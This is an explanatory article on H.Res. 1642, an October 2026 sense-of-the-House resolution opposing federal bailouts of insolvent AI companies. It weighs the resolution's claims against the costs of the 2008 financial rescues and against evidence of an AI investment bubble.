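# The October 2026 House resolution against bailing out AI companies (H.Res. 1642)

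## What the resolution is and why it was written

H.Res. 1642 is a proposed resolution of the United States House of Representatives against bailing out artificial intelligence companies. Greg Casar of Texas and Maxine Waters of California, both Democrats, introduced it on October 29, 2026, with eleven colleagues. It would declare the House's position that an insolvent AI company should go through ordinary bankruptcy, and that federal agencies should not lend it money or buy a stake in it to keep it out of bankruptcy. It would also declare that executives whose recklessness or lawbreaking contributed to the company's failure should be held accountable, and that federal help should go to the workers, retirees and households hurt by the crash.

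Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of left-wing House Democrats. Waters is the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee, which oversees banking and the Federal Reserve. The caucus's *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026) gives their reasons. Casar said of the technology billionaires, "Now they expect taxpayers to bail them out if those bets go bad." Waters cited 2008, when the government rescued banks while millions of people lost jobs, homes and savings.

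### An opinion of one chamber

H.Res. 1642 is a sense-of-the-House resolution, a statement of the House's opinion that creates no law and binds no agency. The legislative tracker Bill Sponsor classifies such measures as simple resolutions, which only one chamber introduces and acts on, so it does not go to the Senate or the president. House members use the form fairly often. In January 2026 they introduced H.Res. 1007, on the use of AI in finance and housing. PolicySoup's *H. Res. 1007 (119th) Bill Overview* similarly describes that resolution as only signaling priorities, without creating law or imposing duties on any agency.

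Some of the coverage wrongly described the resolution as a bill. More Perfect Union (2026), a left-leaning media outlet, announced it in a Substack note that called it "the bill" and received more than 9,400 likes. *Democrats Accidentally Made the Case for Capitalism on AI Bailouts* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, welcomed the resolution, and the page's web address includes "a bill banning AI bailouts". A bill is a proposed statute, which both chambers must pass and the president must normally sign. A ban would require a statute because the Federal Reserve and the Treasury get their rescue powers from existing statutes, and only another statute can take those powers away. Even if the House adopted H.Res. 1642 unanimously, the Fed could still lawfully lend to every borrower it could have lent to before.

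Luckey (2026) describes the measure more accurately in *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*, calling it nonbinding and noting that it leaves the laws on federal assistance and bankruptcy unchanged. But she also writes that it would establish Congress's position, when it would establish only the House's. The sponsors are partly to blame for the confusion, because they wrote in the long title that "Congress must refuse to provide any additional funds" to companies facing collapse, even though "must" has no legal force there.

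Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, suggests that the resolution lets members put their objection to a rescue on record before a panic starts, because they may get no chance to vote against one afterwards. The Fed's emergency lending needs the approval of its board and the Treasury secretary, and the Treasury secretary can use the department's own crisis fund with the president's consent. Neither route needs a new vote of Congress.

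### The financial terms

In an AI bubble, the prices of AI-related firms and the investment in them are well above what the firms' future earnings can justify. This can happen whether or not the technology works. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies, made this point in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2026). He said railroads transformed transportation, but investors in the 1870s still laid far more track than anyone could use at the time. He said the crash led to the longest depression in American history.

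A bailout is public money, guarantees or special regulatory treatment that keeps a failing firm, or its creditors or owners, from bearing its losses. Some critics use the word much more broadly. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, but counts today's tax credits, export promotion and government adoption of AI as a bailout already under way. Those are subsidies, and possibly bad ones, but they don't meet even the institute's own definition because the companies receiving them are not about to collapse.

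A firm is insolvent if it owes more than its assets are worth, or if it cannot pay its debts as they fall due. It is illiquid if it is short of cash now, even if its assets exceed its debts. For example, a company with data centers worth $10 billion, $200 million in the bank and debts of $8 billion is solvent by the first test, with about $2 billion to spare. If $1 billion of that debt comes due and no lender will refinance it, the company cannot pay, so it is insolvent by the second test. If the market price of data centers then falls by 30 percent, the company also owes more than its assets are worth and fails both tests.

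The resolution's clauses on AI companies oppose rescuing "insolvent" ones, so a company that wanted federal help would have an incentive to call itself merely illiquid. That claim would be hard to disprove in a panic, when nobody knows how much a data center would sell for.

Private credit means loans that are made by investment funds and other nonbank lenders and are not traded on public markets. Outsiders often cannot see the terms, which makes it hard to tell how much AI debt exists or who would lose money if the borrowers defaulted. Scherer told The Capitol Forum that many insurers and pension funds have invested in private credit funds, partly for the high returns on AI infrastructure. Some of the people who would lose money therefore never bought a technology share.

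### How the text is laid out

The draft from Casar opens with 23 "whereas" clauses, and its operative clauses come after the word "Resolved". Together with the sponsors' summary, it gives this outline:

- The preamble recounts the 2008 crisis and the technology crash of 2000, then gives figures on the size and debts of today's AI companies, criticizes regulators and the White House, and ends with household electricity bills.
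- The House would oppose any rescue of insolvent AI-related firms, including federal loans, guarantees or capital, and it would oppose such help for financial firms with exposure to AI. It would also oppose shielding executives from the consequences of reckless conduct.
- The House would affirm that AI companies belong in ordinary bankruptcy, that failed financial firms belong in orderly resolution (a winding-down process set by statute), and that culpable executives should give back their gains and pay penalties.
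- The House would support job creation, unemployment, food and housing aid, protection for pension and retirement savers, automatic stabilizers (taxes and benefits that support incomes in a downturn without a new vote of Congress) and reforms to prevent the next bubble.

### The "backstop" dispute of November 2025

The public argument about an AI bailout intensified on Wednesday, November 5, 2025, because of a remark by Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In an onstage interview at a Wall Street Journal conference in California, Friar said that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help it finance advanced chips, according to the CNBC report reproduced in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Says Bubble-Wary Market Needs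 More AI ‘Exuberance’* (2025) led instead with her complaint that investors worried too much about a bubble.

A loan guarantee is a government's promise to repay the lender if the borrower does not. Lenders then charge less interest or make loans they would otherwise have refused. *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure* (Wheeler, 2025) quotes Friar describing it as a guarantee "that allows the financing to happen". Because taxpayers must cover losses if the borrower later fails, a guarantee gives lenders much of what a bailout would have given them. It is not strictly a rescue, since the borrower is still financially healthy when the government signs.

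Friar backed away from the remark the same evening. "OpenAI is not seeking a government backstop for our infrastructure commitments," she wrote on LinkedIn, adding that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". She said she had meant that building industrial capacity takes both the private sector and government. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government backstop* disputed this, calling her original remarks "quite explicit" in context. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, denied in a post on X on November 6 that the company wanted a bailout.

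David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, also responded, writing that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". Briefly's *Governments should not pick winners or losers* also gives his reasoning that the country had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. On November 7, unnamed officials told reporters that the idea was not being considered, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

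Sacks's argument works well against rescuing a single badly run company. It is much weaker if all five companies get into trouble in the same month, which a bursting bubble would threaten. The argument also fits poorly with his November 24 post, in which he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk recession, adding, "We can’t afford to go backwards." Scherer reads that post as a trial balloon for a bailout. The post does not mention one, and it could as easily have been an argument for light regulation. Still, a case for a bailout would need a premise like his, that the economy cannot bear a fall in AI investment.

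Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed harder than any other senator for something firmer than posts on X. In a November 18 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025), she asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, which loan guarantees, tax credits or other subsidies they planned to give AI companies. She also asked whether any official had met with the companies about a backstop, whether anyone had drawn up a plan for one, "explicit or implicit", and how taxpayers would share in the benefits of such a plan if there was one. She set a deadline of December 1.

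The strongest evidence in Warren's letter is her list of what OpenAI had already requested. By her account, the company had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for semiconductor manufacturing to AI data centers. It had also asked, in a letter dated nine days before Friar's interview, for loan guarantees or grants under the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry toward national needs. The retraction therefore withdrew a word, and perhaps the idea of a guarantee for OpenAI's own commitments, but left the company's wider requests for public support in place. Warren also suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately tying itself to the economy so that the government would have no choice but to save it. This is a guess about motive, since a company that was simply growing fast on borrowed money would also have large debts and tangled contracts.

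Warren (2026) wrote to Altman on January 28. She cited reports that OpenAI had committed to more than a trillion dollars of spending without yet turning a profit, and asked for an assurance that it would not seek an open-ended bailout if its revenue fell short. She wanted answers by February 13, according to *OpenAI Queried by Warren on Spending Plans, Bailout Requests* (Borter, 2026).

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, thought the alarm was misplaced, arguing that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. This was meant to reassure people, but it also supports the resolution, because if AI companies can fail without bringing down the economy, refusing to rescue them would do little economic harm.

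### OpenAI's offer of a stake

By the summer of 2026, discussion had shifted from government guarantees to government ownership. Altman had been urging the Trump administration to take a stake in AI companies on the public's behalf, and in April OpenAI outlined a "public wealth fund" that would pool shares donated by AI companies and distribute the benefit to citizens. In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders made a much larger proposal, a one-time 50 percent tax on the top companies, payable in stock. Trump liked the general idea of public stakes, telling reporters that week that they would make Americans partners in the AI boom and "make 'em rich", according to Axios' *Trump* (2026).

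On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI might give the government 5 percent of the company. The Next Web (2026) calculated that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's $852 billion valuation from its March funding round. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) called the conversations very preliminary. OpenAI hoped that other labs would give similar stakes, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had given no sign that they would, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

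A gift of shares is the reverse of a bailout, since the value passes from the company to the public, but critics worried about what would follow. *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout* (Hightower, 2026) treated the wealth fund as preparation for a rescue. The concern has some merit, although none of the reporting shows that OpenAI intended this. A government that holds $42.6 billion of a company's stock, perhaps on behalf of every citizen, loses that money if the company fails, which would give officials a reason to intervene that they do not have today. Axios saw a similar conflict in regulation, because the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model.

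The resolution's clauses on rescues would not cover a donation of shares by a solvent firm. They oppose federal capital for insolvent firms, and such a donation involves no federal capital.

### The Open Markets Institute report

Scherer set out the case against an AI bailout at length in May 2026, in the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*. He observes that supporters of a bailout usually argue that the company is too important to lose, that it deserves help, or both. He responds to the first argument by saying that a technology company, unlike a bank, holds no deposits that people need to pay their bills. It can therefore spend months in Chapter 11, the form of bankruptcy in which a business keeps running while it restructures its debts, without freezing anyone else's money.

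This argument is weakest when applied to lenders. Scherer conceded to The Capitol Forum that many private credit institutions are exposed to AI, and that if they started to fail, the damage could easily spread to the whole financial system. He would put the important ones through the statutory resolution process and keep basic banking functions going, while the people who made the bad investments take the losses. That is harder than letting a software company file for bankruptcy, and he acknowledges that the existing process may be inadequate.

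Scherer's proposals fall into three groups, and the resolution follows nearly the same plan. First, he would let failing companies fail. Second, he would direct public aid to the "real economy" (workers, consumers and small businesses). He singles out retirees, insurance policyholders and electricity customers who might be left paying for power plants that data centers no longer need. Third, he wants Congress to then reform the practices that fed the bubble, such as circular deals in which companies inflate one another's earnings, and debts hidden in shell companies. He would also apply public companies' disclosure rules to large private firms. The preamble does not cite Scherer, and the institute is not on the sponsors' list of endorsing groups, so the similarity may reflect shared politics more than borrowing.

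Casar and Waters are harsher on executives than Scherer is. They would make executives surrender everything they bought with their gains, including yachts and survival bunkers, while Scherer proposes nothing comparable. They also name the federal powers they do not want used. Scherer is stricter on mergers. The resolution asks that bankruptcies not increase concentration in technology or finance, but he wants regulators to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or the smaller cloud companies in a fire sale. He considers allowing such a takeover a covert bailout, because the government would be suspending its ordinary competition rules to save a failing firm.

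He also rejects illiquidity as an excuse for a bailout. A solvent company that has run out of cash can use Chapter 11, he argues, and officials should judge solvency by what the assets would sell for on the open market today, not by what the industry hopes they will be worth later. Even sound assets sell for too little in a panic, as he acknowledges, so his test would class some recoverable companies as insolvent. He accepts this because bankruptcy need not destroy the underlying business. The resolution has no such test and would be stronger with one.

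Scherer doubts that language models will ever be reliable enough to automate much office work, and that part of his case has aged badly. But the case against a bailout does not depend on that doubt, as his railroad example shows. In *The AI bubble could burst*, a later article for The Boston Globe, Scherer and a co-author urged regulators to commit to no AI bailouts, which is close to what Casar and Waters ask of the House.

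### The last week of October 2026

On Monday, October 26, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models and OpenAI's chief rival, released the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. It disclosed an $80.7 billion loss for the first half of the year, much of which it attributed to an accounting change. Two days later The American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, published the draft resolution. The resolution was probably not a response to the prospectus, although *House Progressives Throw Down a Marker* (Dayen, 2026), the magazine's report on it, opens with Anthropic's numbers. Two days is a short time to write a 23-clause preamble, and the preamble includes a complaint that the costs and revenues of major AI firms are not publicly available, which was no longer true of Anthropic once it released the prospectus.

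The draft had Casar's name on it but left the resolution number and committee blank. He and Waters introduced the resolution on Thursday, October 29, as H.Res. 1642.

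## The lesson it draws from the 2008 rescues

Twelve of the preamble's 23 clauses are about the past. Casar's draft argues that "zealous deregulation" freed Wall Street to take excessive risks for profit, which led to a housing bubble and a crash. Congress and the federal agencies then spent, lent or pledged trillions of dollars, much of it to save the financial firms responsible, while government help for homeowners and workers was "wholly insufficient". The draft adds that almost none of the people who issued and sold fraudulent securities faced legal consequences, and many of the most culpable kept their profits. On this account, bankers could expect the same treatment next time, so they had little reason to be careful. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss.

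Waters made the same case in the Congressional Progressive Caucus announcement. After contrasting the bank bailouts with what working people lost, she said, "We cannot let history repeat itself." She meant the rescue as well as the crash, since she added that Americans should never again have to "foot the bill for billionaires' reckless bets." Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, drew a more practical lesson. He said the financial industry was ready in 2008 to get a bailout that suited it, and he wants the caucus to make sure that any bailout after an AI crash benefits the whole country.

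### The damage from the two crashes

Casar and Waters put most of the blame for the 2008 crisis on deregulation and greed. *How Bad Was It?* (2013), by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas economists Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, also blamed lax regulation, along with bad lending by banks, failures at the rating agencies, government incentives that encouraged recklessness, and interest rates that stayed too low for too long.

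The sponsors are right that unemployment reached almost 10 percent. Atkinson and colleagues put the peak at 10 percent, with more than 8.7 million jobs lost.

The preamble cites a loss of wealth "as high as" $30.2 trillion, or $149,000 per working-age adult. This evidently comes from the same Dallas Fed paper, and it is an estimate of the future income people expected to lose, not of savings they had lost. The economists estimated that consumption had fallen about $5,000 a year per working-age adult below its long-run trend. They assumed that people base their spending on the income they expect over a lifetime, so a $5,000 cut in spending means people expect to be $5,000 a year poorer from then on. If the yearly loss is y and the interest rate is r, the whole stream of losses is worth y × (1 + r) / r today. At an interest rate of 3.5 percent, the multiplier is about 29.6, which gives the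 $149,000 after rounding.

The result depends heavily on the interest rate. At 7 percent, the multiplier falls to about 15.3 and the national total to $15.6 trillion. Atkinson and colleagues give two other reasons for caution. Some households may have cut spending because they could not borrow, rather than because they expected to be poorer for life. Others had been spending more than they could sustain during the boom, partly by borrowing against their houses. The authors considered lost output a safer measure and put it at $6 trillion to $14 trillion. The Dallas Fed used that range in the headline of its announcement, *Bottom-line cost of 2007–09 financial crisis* (2013).

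Measured by household net worth, the loss was $16 trillion, or 24 percent, between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009. The median family's net worth fell from $126,400 in 2007 to $77,300 in 2010, according to a Federal Reserve survey reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Great Recession erased nearly 40% of family wealth*. In a later study, Barnichon, Matthes and Ziegenbein estimated that the average American would lose $70,000 of income over a lifetime, according to a Bureau of Labor Statistics summary. The sponsors chose the top of the range, although they wrote "as high as", and their argument would be nearly as strong with $6 trillion.

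The resolution's claim that more than 10 million homeowners lost their houses is harder to assess. It cites no source, and any such count depends on which years it covers and whether it includes people who sold under pressure for less than they owed. Officials feared numbers of that size. The Congressional Research Service (2009) described the Obama administration's February 2009 housing plan as an effort to prevent 7 to 9 million foreclosures. Ten million is more plausible as a total for the whole crisis and its aftermath than for 2007 through 2010, the only years the clause mentions.

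The sponsors also write in the preamble that, after the technology crash of 2000, the economy did not recover its lost jobs until January 2005. They give no source for that date either. If it is right, employment took nearly four years to recover from the recession that began in March 2001. This example fits their argument poorly, because the government let the dot-com companies fail, much as the resolution would have it do with AI companies, and by the sponsors' own account workers still suffered for years. It is a good reason to help workers after a crash, but little evidence for or against bailouts.

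### What the government committed and what it lost

The sponsors say Congress appropriated hundreds of billions of dollars and that other support came to "trillions." Both figures are accurate, but most of the trillions were guarantees that paid out little or nothing, loans that borrowers repaid, and securities that kept their value. The five main rescues the sponsors list each worked differently.

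The bailout law, passed in October 2008, created the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Treasury used much of the money to buy banks' preferred stock, which pays a set dividend and ranks ahead of ordinary shares. The Congressional Budget Office (2024), which prepares cost estimates for Congress, found that about 70 percent of the money went to financial institutions. That part ended with a $9 billion gain, even after a $15 billion loss on the insurer AIG. TARP lost money overall because the mortgage programs cost $31 billion, mostly in grants that homeowners never had to repay, and the carmaker rescues lost $12 billion. GAO's *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2023), a summary from Congress's audit agency, adds that Treasury made $17.5 billion on other AIG shares held outside TARP, which more than covered the AIG loss.

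Households and companies keep cash in money-market funds and expect to get every dollar back. The Congressional Research Service's *Costs of Government Interventions in Response to the Financial Crisis* describes how a large fund failed because it held debt of the bankrupt investment bank Lehman Brothers, and how investors then pulled their money out of similar funds, including sound ones. Treasury then guaranteed the funds, backing the guarantee with its Exchange Stabilization Fund, which Congress had created to steady the dollar.

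The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, guaranteed newly issued bank debt for a fee. According to the FDIC's *Crisis and Response*, officials designed the fees to cover potential losses, and the fees collected far exceeded the actual losses.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac together carried the default risk on more than $5 trillion of American mortgages. The government took control of both companies in September 2008. Treasury promised to buy enough of their preferred stock to keep their net worth from turning negative, according to MIT economist Deborah Lucas. In *The financial crisis bailouts* (2019), she tallied the payments between Treasury and the two companies.

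The Federal Reserve bought mortgage-backed securities, bonds that pay investors from pools of home loans. In the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *The Financial Crisis*, the economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi list how much the Fed originally committed to these purchases and what they eventually cost, along with the same figures for most other parts of the government's response.

In the table below, the TARP figures come from the Congressional Budget Office and GAO, and the figures for the two guarantees come from the FDIC and the Congressional Research Service. The Fannie and Freddie figures come from Lucas. The figures for the Fed's commitment and result come from Blinder and Zandi, and the figure for the amount it spent comes from the resolution's sponsors.

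| Rescue | Committed or covered | Paid out | Result in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 bailout law (TARP) | $700 billion, later cut to $475 billion | $444 billion | $31 billion loss |
| Money-market fund guarantee | More than $3.5 trillion | Nothing | $1.2 billion gain |
| Bank debt guarantee | More than $600 billion over its life | $0.2 billion | $10.2 billion gain |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | $445 billion | $187 billion | $58 billion gain by 2014 |
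| Fed purchases of mortgage securities and related debt | $1.4 trillion | More than $1 trillion | No loss |

During the crisis, some news reports put taxpayers' exposure as high as $23.7 trillion. The Congressional Research Service explains that these totals used the maximum size of each program, or the size of the whole market when a program had no limit, and ignored repayment. Blinder and Zandi counted $12.3 trillion in original commitments and an eventual cost of $1.64 trillion. Fiscal stimulus, such as tax cuts and unemployment benefits, accounted for $1.48 trillion of that cost, and everything else cost about $156 billion.

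The Fed's mortgage purchases hardly belong on a list of bailouts. The Fed was trying to lower long-term interest rates, and homebuyers with steady jobs and good credit soon got mortgages at record-low rates. Banks also benefited because the purchases raised the price of securities they owned, but the Fed was not rescuing any particular failing firm.

The sponsors also object to the Fed's emergency lending, which peaked at more than $1 trillion. The Fed reported no losses on the facilities open to whole classes of borrowers. In the preamble, the sponsors describe the firms that borrowed from the Fed as "facing insolvency or illiquidity", but in the operative clauses they oppose help only for insolvent firms. The Fed could therefore repeat much of its 2008 lending to financial firms without contradicting the resolution.

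### Whether taxpayers made a profit

A cash gain is not quite a profit, because private investors would have charged more to take the risks the government took. The law that created TARP required the Congressional Budget Office to adjust its estimates for market risk. By its final report, every investment had closed, so the office reported the realized cost. It noted that this cost was near the low end of what had seemed possible at the start. In March 2009 it had forecast a cost of $356 billion.

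Lucas argues that the cost of a bailout is the difference between what the government pays and the value of what it receives, measured at the time of the rescue. Suppose Treasury pays $100 for shares in a failing bank that private investors would value at $70. If the bank recovers and Treasury eventually collects $110, cash accounting shows a $10 profit. Under Lucas's method, known as fair value, the rescue still cost $30, because Treasury paid $30 more than the shares were worth with no guarantee that the bank would recover.

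By this method, Lucas puts the cost of the 2008 rescues at $498 billion. Her published article, *Measuring the Cost of Bailouts* (2019), equates that to 3.5 percent of the economy's output in 2009. Fannie and Freddie account for $311 billion of the total, TARP for $90 billion, and mortgage insurance from the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) for $60 billion. The Fed's emergency programs account for $21 billion, the FDIC's expanded coverage for $10 billion, and a small-business lending fund for $6 billion.

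The budget office's $31 billion estimate covers only TARP, so comparing it directly with her $498 billion would be misleading. For TARP alone, her estimate is $90 billion. The two methods disagree most over Fannie and Freddie, where one shows a $311 billion cost and the other a $58 billion gain for the same rescue.

Some of Lucas's numbers are rough. To get the FDIC's $10 billion, she assumed a 10 percent chance that the agency would draw its entire $500 billion credit line from Treasury and fail to repay a fifth of it, assumptions she calls "admittedly arbitrary". Using market prices is also a problem in a panic. The Congressional Research Service asks what terms a hypothetical private investor would have wanted in late 2008, when private credit markets were not working. If fear had pushed prices too low, fair value overstates the cost.

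Even so, her method is the better guide to a future AI rescue, because the officials who approve one will not know whether the money will come back. The good cash results of the 2008 rescues depended on a recovery that nobody could count on. *How Much Do Guarantees and Bailouts Cost the Government?* (Lucas, 2024) finds that governments still underreport what such support costs.

### What the rescues may have prevented

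All the damage described in the preamble happened even though the government intervened. The sponsors do not estimate how much worse it would have been without intervention. Blinder and Zandi tried to, using a statistical model of the American economy from Moody's Analytics, a forecasting firm. They simulated the years after 2008 without certain policies and compared the results with what had happened. Their scenarios include one with no extraordinary government measures and one in which the government passes the full fiscal stimulus but takes no extraordinary measures to save the financial system.

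| | What happened | Stimulus but no financial rescue | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in output, peak to trough | About 4% | 6.5% | Close to 14% |
| Jobs lost | 8.7 million | More than 12.5 million | More than 17 million |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | Nearly 12.5% | Just under 16% |

The middle column is close to what the resolution's principles would have meant in 2008, with federal money for households and none for failing financial firms. In the model, that choice leads to nearly 4 million more job losses. Blinder and Zandi also found that the financial measures did more for growth than the stimulus, and that the two together did more than the sum of their separate effects. Healthier banks lend more, for example, so a tax credit for homebuyers has a larger effect.

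A writer at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, argued in a comment on an earlier version of this work that policies meant to stop a collapse differ profoundly from policies meant to speed a recovery, and that calling both "government intervention" hides the lesson. The resolution has a similar problem, since aid to households can soften a slump without getting banks to lend to one another again.

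These numbers warrant some caution. Most of the financial measures had no precedent, so Blinder and Zandi had to make what they call "simplifying assumptions and judgment calls". In their model, banks with more capital are more willing to lend, and more lending raises investment, so a measure that adds capital will tend to look helpful. Their "financial response" also combines bailouts with the Fed's bond purchases and with stress tests, in which regulators made banks show that they could survive heavy losses. None of their seven scenarios tests the alternative that Casar and Waters favor, orderly resolution of failed financial firms with losses for their creditors. According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics think the panic would have ended by itself and that officials' mistakes made it worse.

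The estimates would have to be very wrong, though, to reverse the conclusion. In the model, the financial measures raised output by about $1.7 trillion over 2010 and 2011 combined. Even half of that would exceed Lucas's $498 billion, which is mostly a transfer from taxpayers to other people, whereas lost output is a loss to the whole economy. Lucas does not argue that the rescues were a mistake either. She describes the view that they averted worse harm as perhaps the dominant one among academic economists, and asks whether taxpayers could have been better protected. This evidence applies mainly to the resolution's clauses about financial firms, since the failure of an AI developer would not by itself stop banks from lending.

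### Penalties and help for homeowners

The sponsors can reply that the government could have saved the financial system and still been harder on the firms and kinder to their customers. Blinder and Zandi largely agree. They advise against bailing out companies unless it is unavoidable, and in that case they would let shareholders take their losses, penalize creditors heavily and repay taxpayers in full.

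The bank program offers some evidence that conditions on aid have an effect. Treasury charged participating banks a dividend of 5 percent for five years and 9 percent after that. When Congress tightened the limits on executive pay in 2009, many banks hurried to return the money, and by the end of that year banks had repaid $121.9 billion of the program's $204.9 billion. But harsh terms can keep weak banks from accepting help in time. The Congressional Research Service notes that getting the best return for taxpayers could conflict with encouraging banks to join and with restoring investors' confidence.

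The sponsors have a strong case on homeowners. TARP's housing programs helped about 3.3 million homeowners at a cost of $31.4 billion, according to GAO, or roughly $9,500 each. Treasury had initially committed $50 billion of TARP money, and the administration's wider housing plan was priced at $75 billion. Blinder and Zandi judged that the main effort to get banks to ease the terms of troubled mortgages was underfinanced, poorly promoted and badly managed, and wrote that it "fell well short of both expectations and needs".

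Much of this relief depended on lenders volunteering to take a loss. Under a 2008 law, the FHA could guarantee up to $300 billion in new mortgages for struggling borrowers if their lenders first cut the debt to 90 percent of the home's current value. Lucas guessed that lenders would refinance about $16.8 billion of mortgages this way, which she thought was reasonable, but actual participation was much lower.

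"Wholly insufficient" is still too strong a description of all the help ordinary people received. The 2009 stimulus law included $224 billion for unemployment assistance and $46 billion for food stamps, and most of the $60 billion that Lucas counts for the FHA was a subsidy to people taking out mortgages. The sponsors' claim about how long the recovery took is better supported. Blinder and Zandi blame part of the delay on the federal government's turn toward austerity in 2011, well before the economy had recovered.

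### Who faced consequences, and who gained

The claim that almost nobody faced legal consequences is broadly right about senior bankers. The best-known exception is Kareem Serageldin, a former Credit Suisse executive who received a 30-month sentence in 2013 for hiding losses on mortgage bonds. Prosecutors also convicted many mortgage brokers and officers of small banks, and large banks paid billions of dollars in settlements, including $13 billion from JPMorgan Chase in 2013. Shareholders bore most of the cost of those settlements, which supports the sponsors' complaint that few individuals were held responsible.

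The reason there were so few cases is less clear. The preamble refers to "fraudulent securities", which implies that crimes were committed and prosecutors lacked the will to pursue them. But prosecutors have to prove that a particular person meant to deceive investors, and in 2009 a jury acquitted two Bear Stearns fund managers accused of doing so. Much of the conduct that caused the crash was reckless but possibly legal. If it was legal, tougher prosecutors would have made less difference than the sponsors suggest, and Congress would have needed to pass different laws.

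The rescues themselves also benefited creditors more than executives. Lucas finds that the largest direct gains went to unsecured creditors, meaning lenders with no claim on specific assets, and above all to those who had lent to Fannie and Freddie. Foreign governments were among them, and China alone held $454 billion of long-term debt from US agencies in mid-2009. Most shareholders of the rescued firms lost nearly everything, though shareholders had gained during the earlier good years because lenders who expected a rescue charged the companies less interest.

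This makes moral hazard largely a problem of cheap credit. If lenders to AI companies expect the government to repay them, they will fund data centers they would otherwise refuse, whatever happens to the executives afterwards. The resolution's call for ordinary bankruptcy, in which creditors take losses, therefore addresses the problem more directly than its demand that executives hand over their yachts.

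## Its evidence that AI is a financial bubble

The rest of the preamble is mostly about the present. Casar and Waters argue that AI companies have borrowed too much, that investors have bid their shares too high, and that a crash could do as much damage as 2008 or more. They give no sources, but several of their numbers match published estimates closely enough to trace. Most of the numbers are roughly right, but many measure how big the AI companies have become, which doesn't show that their shares are overpriced.

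### Debt and private credit

The sponsors write that AI-related firms "hold trillions of dollars in debt", much of it from private credit. The total depends on which firms count as AI-related. In October 2025, JPMorgan analysts estimated that AI-linked companies had about $1.2 trillion in investment-grade bonds. Their list included Apple and the utility Duke Energy, which have many reasons to borrow besides AI. Adding bank loans, riskier bonds and a year of new borrowing could plausibly bring the total to "trillions", but only if the list of companies is that broad.

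The claim about private credit is weaker. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, estimated in January 2026 that private credit funds had lent AI-related firms a little over $200 billion. That was up from almost nothing a few years earlier, so the sponsors are right to worry about the trend. But it was only a sixth of the JPMorgan bond total, and those bonds trade on public markets.

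A modest amount of bad debt can still do harm if a few weak institutions hold most of it. Dayen (2026) points out in *The AI Bailout Could Be Baked Into the AI Bubble* that many private credit firms belong to private equity groups that also own life insurers, and argues that these groups unload bad loans onto the insurers. When a life insurer fails, state guaranty funds pay its policyholders, so the public could bear part of the cost of a crash without any vote in Congress.

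The sponsors also write that borrowing for data centers is "multiples higher than projected revenues", but they don't say whose revenues they mean or over how many years. The claim is easily true if it refers to one year's sales at the two leading independent AI developers. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out to about $68 billion a year. But owing several times a year's revenue isn't by itself evidence of a bubble, since homeowners also owe several times their yearly income and most of them keep up with their payments.

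How long the asset will earn money matters more. A company that borrowed $10 billion at 7 percent for a building that will last 30 years would pay about $0.8 billion a year to repay the loan in equal installments over that time. If it borrowed the same amount for chips that it must replace after five years, it would pay about $2.4 billion a year over five years. With revenue of $2 billion a year, its debt would be five times its revenue in both cases, but it could afford only the building.

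AI data centers are closer to the second case. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80 percent of a data center's cost. The sponsors' argument would have been stronger if they had compared the length of the loans with how long the chips last.

### Stock market returns and the price-to-earnings ratio

The claim that AI-related stocks produced up to 75 percent of the S&P 500's returns since October 2022 probably comes from Michael Cembalest, a JPMorgan strategist. He published the same percentage in September 2025, counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If he is the source, the number was more than a year old when the sponsors introduced the resolution. October 2022 was also the low point of the 2022 market slump, so starting there makes the later gains look larger.

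The sponsors leave out that Cembalest also attributed 80 percent of the index's earnings growth to the same companies. Share prices that rise along with profits are much less worrying than prices that rise without them. The 75 percent figure therefore shows that the market depends heavily on a few companies, which is a real risk, but not that investors are overpaying for them.

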